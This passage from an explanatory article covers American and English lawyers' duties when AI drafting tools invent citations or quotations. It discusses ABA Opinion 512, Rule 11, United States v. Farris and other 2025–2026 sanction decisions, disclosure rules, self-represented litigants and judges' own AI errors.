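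Filings with hallucinated content can burden the courts even if they are a small share of the total. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* counted 712 decisions about such content worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025, when American federal courts were short of judges.

### The duties of an American lawyer

Each state sets its own rules of professional conduct, and nearly all base them on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation.

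The duty of competence requires lawyers to have the knowledge and do the preparation that a task reasonably needs. Under an official comment, they should also keep up with relevant technology. A lawyer who files an invented case without looking it up breaches this duty even if they believed the case was real.

The duty of candour depends on what the lawyer knows. Model Rule 3.3 prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court, so a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot may not have broken that part of the rule when filing. But the rule also requires lawyers to correct a material false statement they have made. If an opponent writes that a cited case doesn't exist, a lawyer who confirms this and stays silent is much more likely to have broken the rule.

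Partners and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that junior lawyers and other staff follow the rules. They can give the citation check to a paralegal, but they must make sure the paralegal knows how to do it and does it.

Lawyers must also keep clients informed. The ABA said in 2018 that this includes telling a current client about a material error, such as one likely to harm the client's case. A lawyer who has filed fabricated authorities may need to tell the client, who may want to hire a different lawyer.

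Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document in a federal trial court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good faith alone isn't a defence. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion and give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A judge can also raise the problem without a motion.

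Rule 11 doesn't govern appeals. Appellate judges rely mainly on Rule 46 of the appellate rules, which lets them discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and on their inherent power to punish abuse of the court process.

### How much checking is enough?

The ABA directly addressed generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and doesn't bind courts, though they cite it. The ABA didn't set a fixed amount of checking, but wrote that the right amount "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted in Vaquill).

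For work that stays in the office, lawyers may only need to check a sample. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every contract, provided they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The ABA also says that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has used it before.

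The sampling advice is sensible, but a lawyer who checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes can conclude only that the tool's error rate is probably below about 14%. A vendor's test on thousands of documents would be much better evidence, if the vendor published it and the documents resembled the lawyer's own.

The ABA is stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority. Checking only a sample of the citations would make little sense, because if one of a brief's 20 citations is false, a lawyer who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of missing it.

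Opinion 512 also says that lawyers should disclose their use of AI if a client asks, or if the output will influence an important decision in the case. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits.

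### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is the clearest appellate decision about a product sold to lawyers. John Farris pleaded guilty in federal court in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he had played a leadership role in drug trafficking, which raised his recommended sentence, and Farris appealed. His publicly paid, court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a main brief and a reply.

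The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited:

- The brief quoted the official commentary to the Sentencing Guidelines as stating that mere presence or knowledge doesn't make someone a participant in a crime.
- It quoted *United States v. Washington* as stating that "simply facilitating the offense" isn't enough, and claimed that the court had reversed a leadership finding. The court had upheld it.
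- It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone. The defendant in that case had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the court had ruled for him on an unrelated point about counting participants.

The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so a mix-up between cases seemed unlikely. On 23 February 2026 they ordered Howe to file a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how anyone had checked the citations.

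Howe admitted everything. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced the first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours, and prepared the reply the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he said he was unfamiliar with it. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

The court removed Howe from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal, but did not fine him. It sent its opinion to the chief judge of the circuit to consider disciplinary proceedings, and also to the trial court and the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris got a new lawyer and a new timetable for briefs, so Howe's mistake delayed his appeal.

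Howe's citations led to real authorities, but the court held that this did not excuse him, because he had still given it false quotations and misleading arguments. That reasoning is persuasive. Such errors are harder for others to catch than invented cases, but anyone who opened *Washington* would have seen that it reached the opposite conclusion.

The court also faulted Howe for relying on "staff" to supervise the AI's work, instead of supervising it himself or having another lawyer do so. It then listed other steps for lawyers to consider, including firm-wide AI policies, honest billing, protecting confidential information and deciding whether to tell clients. This list updates Opinion 512 for lawyers in the circuit, though the court presented it as guidance and didn't claim it was complete.

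### Why similar errors bring different penalties

Four federal appeals courts sanctioned or admonished lawyers over AI errors between February and June 2026.

| Decision | Error | Lawyer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 18 February | 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other misstatements | Blamed public case databases | $2,500 |
| *Dec v. Mullin*, Seventh Circuit, 30 March | A few hallucinated citations on a minor point | Accepted responsibility | Admonishment |
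| *United States v. Farris*, Sixth Circuit, 3 April | Three false quotations and two misstated holdings | Admitted using AI and not checking | No pay, removal, referral for possible discipline |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 3 June | AI errors in a filing | Filed a correction that did not disclose the AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from the court |

Fletcher's lawyer, Heather Hersh, was appealing a sanctions order of about $33,000 that a trial judge had imposed on her firm and another of its lawyers, partly for failing to investigate a claim. The Fifth Circuit ruled for her side in January, but she had damaged the appeal by filing a brief she had not checked.

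Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. She first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges read the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations there. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe this. A judge in another case had warned her about diligence and candour in June 2025.

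In *Dec*, an immigration case, the false citations were in the brief's section on the standard of review, which is how closely an appeals court examines the decision under appeal. Lawyers often reuse this section in other briefs. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, explains that the Seventh Circuit saw no effect on the merits and no strategy behind the errors. Bobb contrasts this with *Farris*, where the errors concerned the central argument, delayed a criminal appeal and created a lot of work for the court.

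That accounts for most of the difference, but the penalties are still inconsistent. Howe was candid and lost his whole fee and his client, while Hersh misled the court and paid $2,500. This is partly because removing Howe also protected Farris, who needed usable briefs.

Trial courts vary even more. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon. These figures include orders to pay an opponent's legal fees as well as fines, so a large one may reflect high legal fees more than a worse mistake.

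In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases from their filing but left the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup. Rollo's first correction in Delaware had the same flaw. A proper correction removes any argument that has lost its support and tells the judge where the error came from. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel" when they learn of such an error.

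An AI draft can contain false evidence as well as false authorities. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal. A citation checker that looks only at case law would have missed this, because testimony has to be checked against the trial transcript.

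### The English approach

England's leading decision covers two cases. In one, a claim against the London Borough of Haringey cited five non-existent authorities. The first judge, Ritchie, could not determine whether AI was responsible, but harshly criticised the solicitors for calling the fakes "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay the costs their conduct had wasted. In the other, a claim against Qatar National Bank, the client had done his own research with AI and his solicitor used it without checking it, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

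In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the High Court heard the two cases together under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court. It held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Unlike the ABA's sliding scale, this duty covers advice to clients as well as court filings.

The court can strike out a case, order lawyers to pay costs, refer them to a regulator, or start contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. It did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, though it considered it had grounds to do so against the barrister acting against Haringey, who was very junior. New Law Journal (2025) reports that the court also told heads of chambers and law firm managers to take "practical and effective measures" on AI, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future cases.

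Contempt usually requires proof that a lawyer knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true. In a 2026 county court case (Grimshaw, 2026, *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215*), a solicitor admitted that he had not verified a paralegal's research and that AI might have produced the false citations. The judge criticised the solicitors but did not start contempt proceedings, because the evidence didn't show that they had acted knowingly rather than negligently or recklessly, according to Solicitor News.

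Prosecutors have made similar errors. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, admitted citing two non-existent cases in an extradition appeal. According to Legal Cheek, it told the court that they probably came from AI, but that the "operative cause" was a human failure to check them. A junior barrister had questioned the cases internally. The CPS left them out of a later written argument without telling the court why, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*.

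In October another fictitious case reached the High Court. A senior prosecutor's written decision to continue prosecuting a child had cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The child's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had drawn from it. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the fake citation made no difference. The question was whether the principles were wrong in law, and they found no such error. They did not say how the citation arose, so it may not have been an AI error.

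The decision makes sense as an answer to the child's challenge, since a correct statement of law can come with a bad citation. But whether a lawyer broke a professional duty doesn't depend on whether the error changed the result, and the judges did not indicate any action over a possible breach.

### Do warnings and vendors' promises change the duty?

A lawyer who never saw a warning can still breach the duty to check. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and judges now assume that lawyers know about hallucinations. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so." Howe's unfamiliarity with CoCounsel didn't help him either, because the Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to learn how a tool can fail before they use it.

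A warning may still affect the penalty, because judges punish recklessness more severely than carelessness. If a vendor discloses that its tool often cites overruled decisions, a lawyer who reads this and doesn't run a citator has ignored a specific danger and is easier to call reckless. A general notice that AI can make mistakes adds much less, since courts already assume lawyers know that. None of the decisions above depended on the wording of a vendor's warning, so this is an argument about what courts might do.

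If ignorance is itself a failure of competence, lawyers cannot protect themselves by leaving a vendor's warning unread. This weakens the objection that detailed disclosure would become a trap for lawyers and that a vaguer product would be safer for them. Disclosure can also help careful lawyers show that their inquiry was reasonable, because they can point out that they checked most closely where the vendor had reported weaknesses.

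The ABA's flexible standard offers the strongest support for excusing a lawyer who relied on a vendor's promise. Lawyers can't repeat all the work behind a professional product, and under Opinion 512, a legal tool may need less checking than a general chatbot. A lawyer who believed an advertisement for "hallucination-free" citations seems less blameworthy than one who took cases from a free chatbot.

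In court, though, *Farris* weakens that argument. The Sixth Circuit said that lawyers need to know a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited Magesh and colleagues' study of Lexis and Westlaw products. Vendors also tell users to verify the output, so a lawyer who relies on the marketing has to explain why they ignored the instructions. A promise that links lead to real documents would not have covered Howe's errors, because his authorities were real.

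A vendor's promise should therefore reduce the penalty in some cases without removing the duty. Courts already treat reliance on other lawyers similarly. According to Law360, the judge in the Delaware federal case found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute.

Whether a lawyer can reasonably trust a paid database depends on which part they use. The Sixth Circuit ordered Howe to supply copies of his authorities from Westlaw or LexisNexis, so it was willing to trust Westlaw's copies of decisions even though it faulted him for trusting Westlaw's AI. These positions are consistent because a stored opinion is a copy of what a court wrote, while an AI summary is new text that may be wrong. A lawyer can reasonably rely on Westlaw for the text of *Washington* but has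 to read that text before stating what the case decided.

### Rules that require lawyers to disclose or certify AI use

Some judges want a separate statement about AI. In May 2023, shortly after the *Mata* filings became news, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a human had checked what it wrote. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar court-wide rule that also covered self-represented litigants, but dropped it after receiving 13 comments.

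Many of the comments argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead of requiring a certificate of human review. A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it might sign a certificate just as carelessly. Howe spent six hours revising his draft and could have certified in good faith that a human had reviewed it.

A rule about AI use is also hard to define, because word processors, search engines and research databases increasingly contain generative AI, and a lawyer may not know whether a filing involved it. Requirements differ from judge to judge, so lawyers who practise in several courts may break one by mistake. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose AI helped to write 30 of every 100 briefs, and three of those 30 contain a false citation. A clerk who checks only the disclosed briefs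 can find all three by reading 30. If AI helped with 95 of the 100, the clerk would have to read 95, which saves almost no work.

The better argument for certification is that it makes people stop and think just before filing. That may help self-represented litigants most, because they are less likely to know the existing rules. A certificate also makes it harder for a lawyer to claim later that they didn't know they had to check. It is unclear whether the certification rule the Fifth Circuit rejected would have worked. The court wrote in 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but it had no comparison to show what would have happened under the rule.

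The Ninth Circuit took a narrower approach in *Lnu*, requiring certification only from the sanctioned firm, for two years. This puts the extra paperwork on lawyers who have already shown that the ordinary rule wasn't enough. Requiring copies of cited cases, as the Sixth Circuit did when it questioned Howe, may be more useful than either kind of certificate, because a lawyer can't obtain a copy of a case that doesn't exist.

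Checking before filing also can't protect a judge from AI use during a hearing, because a lawyer who reads out a chatbot's answer seconds after it appears has no time to check the cases it cites. Davis (2026), *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that a judge caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer her questions and barred the practice in her court.

### Self-represented litigants and judges

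Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but they have no professional licence to lose, and courts often give them more leeway. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented Americans who had received monetary sanctions for litigating with AI by about March 2026, more than half of them since December. The largest sanction was over $66,000. Charlotin warned that hallucinations are often only one factor in these penalties, because many of the litigants also bring repeated, baseless cases.

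Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a "scandal" that AI tools have betrayed so many people who can't afford a lawyer. These people are harder to blame than Howe. They may not know what a citator is, and may have turned to a chatbot because they had no other help. But the opponent still has to pay someone to look for the fake cases, and is left with that cost if the court always excuses the mistake. A warning first and a costs order for repeated errors seems a fair compromise.

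Judges can introduce false authorities themselves or adopt those a lawyer supplies. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court signed a divorce order that cited two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. In June 2025, the state's court of appeals threw it out and fined the lawyer $2,500.

A month later, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts went out before the usual review. Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and a party who receives a ruling based on a fake case may have to pay for an appeal to correct it. Wingate's new procedure requires a second clerk to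 review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.
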